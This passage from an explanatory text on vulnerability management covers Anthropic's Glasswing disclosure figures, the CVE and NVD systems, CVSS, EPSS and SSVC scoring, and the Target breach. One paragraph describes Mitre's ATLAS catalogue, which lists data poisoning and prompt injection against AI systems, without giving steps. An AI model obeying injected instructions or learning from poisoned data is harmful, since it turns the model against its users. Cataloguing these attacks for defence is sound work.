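Between the two dates, Anthropic's count of reports rose by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about 3. Some of the growth may come from wider counting, because the November figures include flaws found by every Claude model.

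In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more work than they could handle. Several had told the company so, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that have already been patched.

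By November, the 90-day period no longer explained the gap between reports and patches, because all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches counted by then had gone to those flaws, 967 of them, or 61 percent, would still have had no known patch. Some of the reports were probably wrong, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its early ones without checking them, and it may have missed some unannounced patches.

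Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Anthropic says its customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies have paid staff and don't have to coordinate with outsiders, but it is unclear whether their flaws were as hard to repair.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost nothing had been patched. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. It publishes a hash of each finding, as Charlie Miller did with his exploit in 2005, so that outsiders can later check that the details have not changed. But a hash cannot show that a flaw is real or serious, so readers have to trust Anthropic's totals until it reveals the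 findings.

The findings revealed so far give some support to Schneier's doubts. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own ledger of findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which could explain some of the difference. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but he took these figures from Anthropic's own pages.

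Inflated ratings matter to a volunteer who can fix two flaws this month and has to choose from ten reports. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers sort reports. When its tools produce a suggested patch, Anthropic includes it with the report. Somebody still has to read the patch before accepting it. A tired maintainer who skips this step or hands it to a helpful stranger takes the same risk that Collin took with Jia Tan.

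## The CVE list and the shared vocabulary of flaws and attacks

A server owner who heard about Heartbleed in 2014 could look for one number, CVE-2014-0160, in vendors' notices, scanner results and news reports. Before 1999, flaws had no such numbers, so anyone who wanted to know whether two warnings concerned the same flaw had to read both and decide.

### Why Mann and Christey wanted only a list

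David Mann and Steve Christey ran into this problem at Mitre, which was trying to combine the results of security tools from several companies. Their 1999 paper, *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, describes how three sources gave three different names to a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files across a network.

| Source | Name |
|---|---|
| X-Force, a database | nfs-guess |
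| CyberCop, a scanner | NFS file handle guessing check |
| CERT, in an advisory | SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches |

The CERT advisory also covered other flaws. CyberCop had 13 tests for NFS problems, X-Force had 20 entries, and a third database had 4. Mann and Christey therefore could not tell how many NFS flaws existed or which tool found the most.

Matching *n* databases in pairs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, or 45 for ten databases. If every database matches its entries to one shared list, ten tables are enough. This loses some precision, because a database entry may cover several list entries or only partly overlap with one.

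Mann and Christey wanted each entry on the list to have only a unique name and a description long enough to tell it from the others. If the whole industry had to agree on a more detailed format first, it might never get a list, because a company that makes scanners thinks of a flaw as something to test for, while one that detects intrusions thinks of the traffic an attack produces. Even within Mitre, Mann and Christey had failed to find a workable way to record exactly which operating systems each flaw affected. They compared the situation to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table.

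The list also had to be free to copy, since some of the most complete databases were under copyright. Mann and Christey thought the list might need a single neutral authority to settle disputes between competing companies.

Mitre published the first list in September 1999 as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Security companies announced compatible products at once, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). Others held back, including Marcus Ranum's company, which sold intrusion detectors. Ranum thought the list was a good start but too basic. In a message quoted in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Doty, 1999), he said that his team would have to add more than 500 entries before it could use CVE names in its alerts, and that he expected other vendors to "wait and see".

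### One record, from the number to the scanner

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE number. A CNA may be a vendor that numbers flaws in its own products, a national response team, a bounty platform or a group of researchers. Red Hat, which packages Linux, assigned CVE-2014-0160 to Heartbleed. Codenomicon, which had found the flaw independently, received a different number, CVE-2014-0346, which Mitre then rejected as a duplicate.

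Marlow is not a CNA, so Vera would ask for a CVE number from CERT/CC or from Mitre, which covers products that no other CNA does. CISA (2025) counted more than 460 CNAs. CISA pays for the programme and Mitre runs it. A 24-member board advises Mitre, which makes the final decisions. runZero counts three CISA officials on the board.

The CVE record for Heartbleed contains its ID number, a sentence describing the flaw and the affected versions of OpenSSL, and links to notices about it. Newer records can include more detail, but not every CNA provides it.

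Most of the detail has come from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST opened in 2005. The NVD copies each new CVE record within an hour, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age*. A NIST analyst may then "enrich" the record.

| What the analyst adds | For Heartbleed | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Product names in a standard format | Each affected version of OpenSSL | Matching the record to installed software |
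| Type of weakness | CWE-125, reading beyond the end of a buffer | Finding and counting similar mistakes |
| Severity | A score from 0 to 10 | Deciding what to patch first |

Suppose the dental clinic's scanner finds OpenSSL 1.0.1f on a server. It looks up that product name in its copy of the NVD and reports CVE-2014-0160. A second company's patching tool uses that number to find the right update, and a third company's intrusion detector uses it to label attacks. If nobody has added the product names to the NVD entry, a scanner that depends on them finds no match and gives the clinic a clean report for a vulnerable server. Some companies write their own tests, so their scanners would still catch the flaw.

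### CWE, ATT&CK and ATLAS

Mitre also maintains lists of the kinds of mistake programmers make and the methods attackers use. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) covers the mistakes. The Paperbarn flaw belongs to CWE-22, "path traversal", along with thousands of flaws in other programs. Mitre published the first version of CWE in 2006, drawing on CVE records and categories that researchers and toolmakers already used. People outside Mitre still propose changes. Companies use CWE to train programmers and to label the results of tools that analyze code.

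Mitre also publishes a yearly ranking of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. It scores each weakness by multiplying the number of recent CVE records by their average severity, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1. The ranking includes only flaws that somebody looked for, found and reported. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code in another visitor's browser, came first in 2024. It is easy to find in plug-ins for WordPress websites, and companies that specialise in those plug-ins assign thousands of CVE numbers a year. The records alone can't show how much of its rank comes from the number of such flaws and how much from the number of people looking for them.

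ATT&CK describes what intruders do. Mitre began it in 2013 to record their behaviour inside Windows networks and published it in 2015. It groups techniques by purpose, such as getting in, stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Its entry for WannaCry includes attacking a remote service and encrypting the victim's files. Mitre's analysts compile it mostly from public reports of intrusions. Defenders use it to check which techniques they would notice, and a red team can use it to imitate a particular criminal group.

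An intrusion can enter ATT&CK only if somebody noticed it, understood it and published an account of it. Security companies investigate mainly for customers who can pay, and a new method makes a better report than an old one. A technique that appears in fifty reports may be popular with attackers or just easy to detect. A company that can detect 80 percent of the techniques in ATT&CK therefore can't assume it would detect 80 percent of attacks.

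ATLAS applies the same format to attacks on AI systems. Mitre, Microsoft and other organisations published its first version in 2020. The techniques it lists include poisoning the data a model learns from, and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. ATLAS includes case studies and marks each as an incident or an exercise. Including exercises lets it cover attacks before criminals use them, but also makes it partly a record of what researchers chose to try. A developer can use ATLAS to decide what to test for, but not to estimate how likely each attack is.

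### The contract that nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of Mitre, warned in a letter that the government contract for CVE would expire the next day. Mitre said it would add no new records after that, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Existing records would stay available, but a flaw found the following week might have had no common name.

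Late that evening CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*. CISA later said there had been "no funding issue" but a "contract administration issue", which it had settled before the contract lapsed. This is hard to reconcile with Barsoum's statement, the day after his letter, that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the programme going.

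Others had already begun preparing for a CVE without its sponsor. Several board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit they had spent a year planning, to take over the programme. The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. This gave users a second place to look up flaws, but the database is built on CVE numbers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, so it still depended on the original list. Luxembourg's incident response centre started GCVE, in which each participating organisation issues its own numbers without asking a central office. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped.

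The second deadline passed quietly because CISA and Mitre had renegotiated the contract. The board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member who helped found the CVE Foundation, said he understood that CVE used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now had assured funding. The foundation began to reconsider its plans.

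Mitre has cited legal protections in refusing a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, which one person close to the programme called "a mystery contract with a mystery number". As a result, even the people who advise the programme cannot check how long the money will last or what Mitre must do for it.

### NIST stops enriching every record

NIST had fallen behind in early 2024 and never caught up. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but new ones arrived faster. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich them all. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists the flaws that still get priority:

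- flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are using
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, including operating systems, web browsers and security products

NIST still lists all other flaws but marks them "Not Scheduled". It gave the same label to the backlog of records published before 1 March 2026. The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's list, which NIST had always enriched first. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA had supplied one. It now reanalyses a changed record only if the change affects what its analysts added. Users can email NIST to request an exception.

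NIST blamed a 263 percent increase in submissions between 2020 and 2025. That figure, which CISA later repeated, is probably too high. The CVE programme published about 18,300 records in 2020, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 48,171 for 2025. The 2025 total is 263 percent of the 2020 total, so the increase was about 163 percent. NIST may have counted submissions differently, but the match suggests that somebody mistook the 2025 total as a percentage of the 2020 total for the percentage increase.

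Even so, the workload has grown quickly. In April, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135 new records for 2026. By 18 September there were more than 67,000, and a newer forecast put the year's total at about 96,000, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). If NIST enriched 42,000 records again, it would cover about 44 percent of that total. These figures measure how much work NIST leaves undone, but not how many owners have missed a flaw as a result. Counting those owners would require comparing what scanners reported with what was installed.

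Users of software like Paperbarn might lose out. The federal government does not use Paperbarn, and it is not critical software, so NIST would have marked the flaw "Not Scheduled" when Marlow published its patch on day 960. The flaw might have qualified after the intruder copied the clinic's records on day 975, but only if CISA had learned of the attack. If Marlow or its CNA had put accurate product names in the record, the clinic's scanner could have found the flaw without NIST's help.

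Mitre has also acknowledged that 87 percent of its own recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times, and it plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). The percentage doesn't show how large the errors are, but researchers who use these times to measure how quickly attackers or analysts respond have to allow for the errors.

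### One sponsor or several

CISA argues that CVE should stay in public hands because private owners would put "shareholder value over national security". This is a fair objection to selling the list to a security company, but a weak one to the CVE Foundation, which would have no shareholders. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA told Help Net Security that a service the whole world uses should not depend on a "single point of failure". The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wants other governments to help pay for a successor with more open governance. CISA itself has considered more varied funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*.

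Several sponsors could pay for one list, which would have made the scare of April 2025 less likely. Dividing the numbering between independent lists is riskier. A system like GCVE can stop two organisations from issuing the same number, but they could still give the same flaw different numbers. Heartbleed received two numbers even within CVE, but Mitre had the authority to reject one. Rival lists with no common authority would bring back the 1999 problem of working out which entries describe the same flaw.

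The programme is already considering duplicate reports from AI tools. In August 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed a pilot for CNAs that do frontier AI research, and asked a small group to review how CNAs should handle duplicate findings and who should get credit for them.

Enrichment is easier to divide among organisations, because a flaw keeps one name even if two of them rate its severity differently. CISA already adds details to CVE records through a project called Vulnrichment, and wants to let more organisations do the same. CNAs could also do more of the work, since they know their own products better than an analyst at NIST does. But a vendor has a reason to play down its own flaws, and 460 organisations will not all be equally careful. Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, says the two biggest problems for any vulnerability database are the time that analysis takes and the fact that the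 work never ends. Dividing the work would bring in more people to do it, but someone would still have to check the results.

ENISA is becoming a "top-level root", one of the organisations that oversee CNAs. This would give Europe a larger role in running the existing CVE list without starting another.

Congress may tie the CVE list more closely to the US government by writing CISA's role into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposed addition to the annual defence bill that responds to the events of 2025. The amendment would also give CISA a say in who joins the CVE board, according to runZero, and require CISA and NIST to write a ten-year plan for CVE and the NVD. A role fixed in law would be harder to drop by accident, but *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026)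 reports that CISA officials warned that rigid rules could stop the programme adapting. In early November the defence bill was still stalled in the Senate.

More American control could also push European governments further away from the CVE list. CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of a CVE number. Marlow might then have to report the same flaw under different identifiers in Brussels and Washington.

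## Heartbleed's severity score, Target's certificate and the problem of measuring security

The severity score in a CVE record is supposed to help system owners decide what to patch first. Heartbleed let strangers read passwords and private keys from a large share of the web's encrypted servers. In April 2014, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 5.0 out of 10, or medium. Its staff added a note that the leaked memory might hold keys and passwords, and that owners should consider what data they were protecting.

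The score came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A working group designed it for an American government advisory council, and FIRST, the association of incident response teams, has maintained it since 2005. A scorer answers set questions about a flaw, each answer has a number, and a formula combines the numbers into a "base score". This score describes the flaw in general, regardless of who is running the software.

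### One flaw, two scores

Version 2 of CVSS was in use when Heartbleed became public. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) lists at least seven drafts of its formula. The table compares version 2 with version 3.1, using the numbers in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*.

| Question | Version 2 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker work over a network? | Yes: 1.0 | Yes: 0.85 |
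| Is the attack complicated? | No: 0.71 | No: 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No: 0.704 | No: 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | Not asked | No: 0.85 |
| Exploitability (the product of these, times 20 or 8.22) | 10.0 | 3.89 |
| How much secret information leaks? | Partial: 0.275 | High: 0.56 |
| Impact (this number, times 10.41 or 6.42) | 2.86 | 3.60 |

Heartbleed did not let an attacker change data or stop the server, so those two kinds of damage add nothing to its impact score. Version 2 gives (0.6 × 2.86 + 0.4 × 10.0 − 1.5) × 1.176 = 4.96, which rounds to 5.0. Version 3.1 adds impact to exploitability and rounds the sum up to 7.5, a high score.

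Most of the increase comes from a change in one definition. In version 2, the highest rating for leaked information meant an attacker could read everything on the machine. Heartbleed revealed only pieces of one program's memory, so the scorer had to choose "partial". Version 3 also allows the highest rating when an attacker gets only some of the information but disclosing it does serious harm, and FIRST gives a web server's private keys as an example. With the lower rating, Heartbleed would score 5.3 under version 3.1.

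The Paperbarn flaw also scores 7.5, because it lets a stranger read private files over the internet. CVSS does not account for how many people use the software, so a flaw in a program with 5,000 customers can score the same as one in software that protects much of the web. A prankster also used the Paperbarn flaw to hang a warehouse's server. A scorer who counts the hang as a partial loss of service gets 8.2, and one who counts it as a total loss gets 9.1, which is rated critical.

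Version 4, released in November 2023, gives Heartbleed a score of 8.7. It separates damage to the faulty system from damage to other systems, and accounts for whether an attack depends on particular conditions at the target. According to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), critics had complained that version 3.1 represented human safety and industrial equipment poorly. Scorers can now record a danger to safety, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how hard recovery would be, but these entries do not change the score.

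FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also introduces new names for its scores. A score based only on the flaw itself is now called CVSS-B. If the owner of the affected systems adds information about those systems and about current threats, the result is called CVSS-BTE. FIRST hopes the names will remind people that the base score is only a starting point.

### Whether the formula has a justification

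Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC criticized the formula in a 2018 paper. A scorer can reasonably say that an attack over the internet is worse than one that requires touching the machine. But version 3 assigns them values of 0.85 and 0.2, which implies that the first is 4.25 times as bad as the second. FIRST had published no evidence for these numbers or for the way the formula combines them. In some cases, though not for Heartbleed, the formula raises a number to the 15th power.

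Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* how FIRST's experts produced the formula. The experts rated a set of real flaws, from low to critical, and hired mathematicians to find a formula that scored each flaw within its rated range. No formula fitted perfectly, so the experts accepted errors of up to 0.5 points. They did not publish the data needed to repeat the exercise.

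Spring, one of the formula's main critics, then helped to test it. He and his co-authors took the 66 most common sets of answers, which cover 90 percent of the flaws in the NVD with version 3.1 scores. Twelve of the experts who maintain CVSS compared pairs of these sets and said which was worse in each, and a voting procedure merged their rankings. The formula's scores differed by an average of 0.13 points, and by at most 0.40, from the closest scores that agreed with the merged ranking. It put only one of the 66 in the wrong severity band.

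The formula therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions well for common flaws. The test did not cover about 2,400 less common sets of answers, and it could not show that the maintainers' opinions were right. Mell and colleagues agree that most of the arithmetic is invalid, but think the scores can still be used to rank flaws. On this view, an owner can say that a flaw scored 7.5 is worse than one scored 5.0, but not that it is one and a half times as bad.

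### Scorers who disagree with themselves

Even a good formula gives unreliable scores if people answer its questions differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who score flaws at work to rate four flaws each. One flaw let a malicious document take over a computer when the victim opened it in Adobe Acrobat. About 60 percent called this a local attack, and 40 percent called it a network attack because the document might arrive by email. FIRST classifies it as local in its own examples.

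Scorers also had to judge whether an attack could affect anything beyond the faulty component's own area of control, a question that version 4 has dropped. Answers split about 60 to 40 for every flaw the researchers used to test this question, which suggests that many people were guessing. One participant said that asking ten colleagues was like tossing ten coins.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two new ones, and 68 percent gave a different severity rating. For each flaw, between 34 and 56 percent changed their rating. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them.

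These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. The researchers chose questions that experts already argued about, and participants worked from short descriptions without colleagues to check their answers. Even so, 85 percent of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80 percent still found it useful. NIST no longer routinely adds its own score, so for many flaws the only published score may now come from the vendor.

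### Severity and actual attacks

Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci asked whether attackers use high-scoring flaws more often than others. They borrowed the case-control method, which doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer by checking whether more cancer patients had smoked than similar people without cancer. In an early version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), the researchers took flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had seen attackers use and compared them with flaws of the same age, in the same software, that could do the same kinds of damage. They repeated the random sampling 400 times.

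Their 2014 paper concluded that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. A published exploit was a better guide, and the best guide was whether criminals were selling an exploit for the flaw. The researchers compared the benefit of fixing those flaws to that of wearing a seat belt. But Symantec mainly saw attacks on its own customers, so the researchers may have counted some exploited flaws as unexploited.

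Other data suggest that "random" is a little harsh. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports on a sample in which 432 flaws had the maximum score of 10. Attackers had used 41 of those, or 9.5 percent, compared with 235 of the other 6,118, or 3.8 percent. Attackers were more than twice as likely to use a flaw that scored 10, but an owner who fixed only those flaws would have missed 85 percent of the flaws they used.

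Defenders of CVSS reply that it measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is. FIRST has long told users not to treat the score as a measure of risk. Bruce (2019), an engineer on Intel's product security team, answered Spring's paper in a mailing-list thread titled *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. He blamed organisations for using the score alone, which he called a "vulnerability management 101 problem".

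This is a fair defence of the formula, but some organisations have no choice about how they use the score, whatever FIRST advises. The payment-card industry requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, according to FIRST's *User Guide*. Art Manion of CERT/CC, who co-wrote Spring's paper and contributed to CVSS, told TechTarget that the scoring system has major problems (*CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*).

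### Predicting exploitation or asking questions

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the chance that attackers somewhere will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its model learns from past attacks which features are associated with exploitation, such as the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description and published exploit code. It gives each flaw a new score between 0 and 1 every day.

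The developers of EPSS tested it in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). In the table, coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Fix flaws with a high score in EPSS version 2 | 69.9% | 18.5% |
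| Fix flaws with a high score in EPSS version 3 | 90.4% | 24.1% |

An owner relying on CVSS would have to repair 58.1 percent of all published flaws to cover about 82 percent of the exploited ones, compared with 7.3 percent for an owner relying on EPSS version 3.

The improvement is large, though the developers had an interest in the result. EPSS can be trained only on attacks that somebody detected, and it doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST publishes the general method and the scores but not the data or the model, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Scores can also change suddenly when new information arrives or the developers update the model, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025).

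Many small chances can also add up. If a hospital has 200 different flaws, each with an EPSS score of 0.01, the chance that attackers will use at least one of them somewhere in the next 30 days is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent, assuming the chances are independent. EPSS does not estimate how likely they are to attack that hospital.

In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing the formula with a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an action. In their method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the owner of a server asks whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the server is, how useful the flaw would be to an attacker, and how much harm an attack could do to people and to the organisation's work. The answers determine whether the owner defers the repair, schedules it, does it early or does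 it immediately.

Two owners can get different results for the same flaw. The dental clinic, whose Paperbarn server is open to the internet, might have to act as soon as attacks begin, while an office that uses Paperbarn only on an internal network could wait for scheduled maintenance. CISA's June 2026 order to federal agencies, with its four questions and deadlines, takes the same form.

A decision tree avoids the doubtful arithmetic of CVSS, and managers can see why it gave a particular recommendation. Somebody still has to decide which combination of answers to its questions is an emergency, and people can disagree about those answers just as CVSS scorers disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own index on 600 Microsoft flaws and found that they ranked the flaws very differently. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure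 different things, but an organisation that changes systems will also change which flaws it repairs first.

### What Target's assessor examined

Owners and customers also want to know whether a whole organisation is secure, and many rely on certificates. In September 2013 an assessor certified that Target, one of the largest American retailers, met the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the card companies' rules for businesses that handle card data. About two months later, intruders entered its network. They stole 40 million card numbers and the names and contact details of up to 70 million people.

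Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reconstructed the theft, mainly from press reports, in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | Target receives its certificate |
| 12 November | Intruders enter its network |
| 15 to 28 November | They test their program on a few cash registers |
| About 28 November | Symantec's antivirus software reports suspicious behaviour on a server |
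| 30 November | Most registers carry the program, and FireEye's detection software sends urgent alerts |
| 2 December | More alerts arrive, and card data starts to leave the network |
| 12 December | The Justice Department tells Target |
| 19 December | Target tells the public |

The intruders first stole a password from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and project management. Fazio reportedly relied on a free antivirus program that did not scan continuously. The intruders somehow moved from there to Target's cash registers, where their program copied card data from memory before the register encrypted it.

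Target later told investors that the assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". The card standard required anyone connecting to that portion from outside to give a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The billing system was not in that portion, and a former manager said Target rarely asked small contractors for a second proof. The certificate therefore depended on a boundary between the billing system and the card network that did not stop the intruders.

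Within days of discovering the theft, Target hired testers from Verizon, who found how weak the boundary was. Brian Krebs, who had broken the news of the theft, later obtained their report, which showed that the testers had got into a set of deli scales in one shop and could communicate from there with cash registers in another. An assessor with a list of required controls may never try the sort of route that penetration testers look for.

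Target had the detection tools that a careful company would buy. FireEye's software could delete malicious programs automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. The alerts used the generic name "malware.binary", and if the software often raised false alarms, staff may have assumed these were false too. An assessor can confirm that a company has an alarm much more easily than that somebody will respond to it on the last weekend of November. John Mulligan, Target's finance chief, told the Senate committee that the company was now asking "hard questions" about its judgements, according to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach senate report* (2014).

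### How the card industry answered

After an earlier theft from a certified company, a Visa executive defended the card industry's standard against critics in 2009 by saying that investigators had never found a breached business that was compliant when the breach happened. This claim is hard to test because investigators search a breached company closely for any lapse and usually find one, but nobody searches companies that have not been breached as closely.

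There is some evidence that companies lapse after certification. In Verizon's payment security reports, the share of organisations that met the whole standard at an interim check fell from 55.4 percent in 2016 to 27.9 percent in 2019. This supports the industry's claim that many breached companies were no longer compliant. But it also means customers can learn little from a certificate about a company's security six months later.

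From October 2015, the card industry also usually made American shops that could not read chip cards pay for fraud committed there with counterfeit copies of those cards. Target spent about $100 million on new registers and cards. Chips make it much harder to turn stolen card numbers into a copy that works in shops, though they do not prevent the theft of the numbers. Newer versions of the standard require companies to test the boundary around their card systems, and since March 2025 they have required a second proof of identity from nearly everyone entering those systems.

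### Flaws in the standards

A company can also follow a standard exactly and still be insecure. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for flaws in three American standards, as they might in software. The standards cover federal tax records, payment cards and the electricity grid. The researchers assumed that an organisation did exactly what each rule required and no more, and looked for the dangers that remained.

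The researchers found 148 problems in the standards. Experts at organisations that used the standards reviewed 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own workplaces, and thought 10 more could plausibly occur elsewhere. The experts did not review the other 99, so the total is less certain than the confirmed cases. The card standard left a gap by allowing a month to install critical patches. A merchant could have met that deadline and still caught both the Code Red and Blaster worms.

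Rock Stevens led the team while at the University of Maryland. He and his co-authors tried to report the problems, as Vera reported hers to Marlow, but found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard. They had mixed success in getting the standards changed.

Supporters of standards see them as a minimum that stops the worst neglect. A security manager who cannot persuade the directors to pay for a firewall can tell them that without one the company will lose the right to take card payments. Standards also give a small business with no security staff a list of things to do. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme requires five basic measures, including prompt patching and limits on who can use powerful accounts. The government says that organisations with the certificate make 92 percent fewer insurance claims, though some of that difference is probably because careful organisations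 are more likely to apply.

Target's case is compatible with this view, since meeting a minimum standard does not guarantee that a company can stop a determined intruder. The danger comes when directors or customers treat meeting the minimum as proof of safety, or when passing the audit uses up money the company needed to monitor its alarms.

### Why losses are hard to count

The best test of a score or certificate would be whether the organisations that use it lose less. That requires reliable loss figures, but many published ones come from surveys. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that one or two answers often account for most of a survey's total estimated loss.

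Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 of a country's 1 million companies. Twenty report losing $10,000 each, one reports losing $50,000, and the rest report no losses. The reported losses total $250,000, so the researcher multiplies by 1,000 and estimates a national loss of $250 million. If the company that lost $50,000 types two extra zeros, the estimate rises to $5.2 billion. If it leaves out two zeros, the estimate falls only to about $200 million. Such mistakes do not cancel out, because a reported loss cannot be below zero but has no upper limit.

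Honest answers can cause the same trouble, because losses have a heavy tail, meaning a few enormous events make up much of the total. Maillart and Sornette (2010) found that data breaches that lost ten times as many personal records were only about five times as rare, so the larger breaches added more to the total than the smaller ones did. In such data, the average keeps rising as researchers collect more cases, and last year's average is a poor guide to next year's. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2015) fitted a less extreme pattern to later data and found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over a decade. Both studies measured losses in records, which are easier to count than money.

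Many incidents are never counted. Target learned of its theft from the Justice Department, and a smaller company might never have learned of one. Other victims know about an attack but don't report it. When the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a criminal group that encrypted victims' files for ransom, it found that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had gone to the police. The share may differ for other crimes.

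Even a well-documented loss figure depends on whose losses it includes. Target reported that the theft cost it $292 million, of which insurers paid $90 million. That total excludes the card replacement costs that Target did not repay to banks, and the time customers spent checking their accounts.

### Which precautions go with fewer break-ins

Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme (2021) reviewed research on these questions in *Quantifying Cyber Risk*. They found that simple comparisons can make security look harmful, since companies that spend more or patch more suffer more break-ins. This is probably because attractive targets face more attacks and also buy more protection.

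An invented example has 1,000 banks and 1,000 bakeries, and good security halves the risk for both.

| | Good security | Broken into | Poor security | Broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Bakeries | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 182 (18.2%) | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) |

Woods and Böhme found that studies which allowed for how exposed and attractive to attackers each organisation was usually found fewer break-ins where security was better. A researcher who looked only at the totals would instead conclude that good security more than doubles the risk. The link between better security and fewer break-ins was clearest when researchers combined several signs of good security, since any single sign, such as budget size, is a poor measure.

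In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) used 258 measurements taken from outside each organisation's network, including signs of badly configured servers and malicious traffic, to predict which organisations would have a security incident. Their model flagged about 90 percent of the organisations that later had an incident and about 10 percent of those that did not. If 100 of 10,000 companies have an incident in a year, such a model would flag 90 of them along with 990 others, so only about one flagged company in twelve would have an incident. An insurer could use these flags to set prices, but a flag would be weak evidence against any one company.

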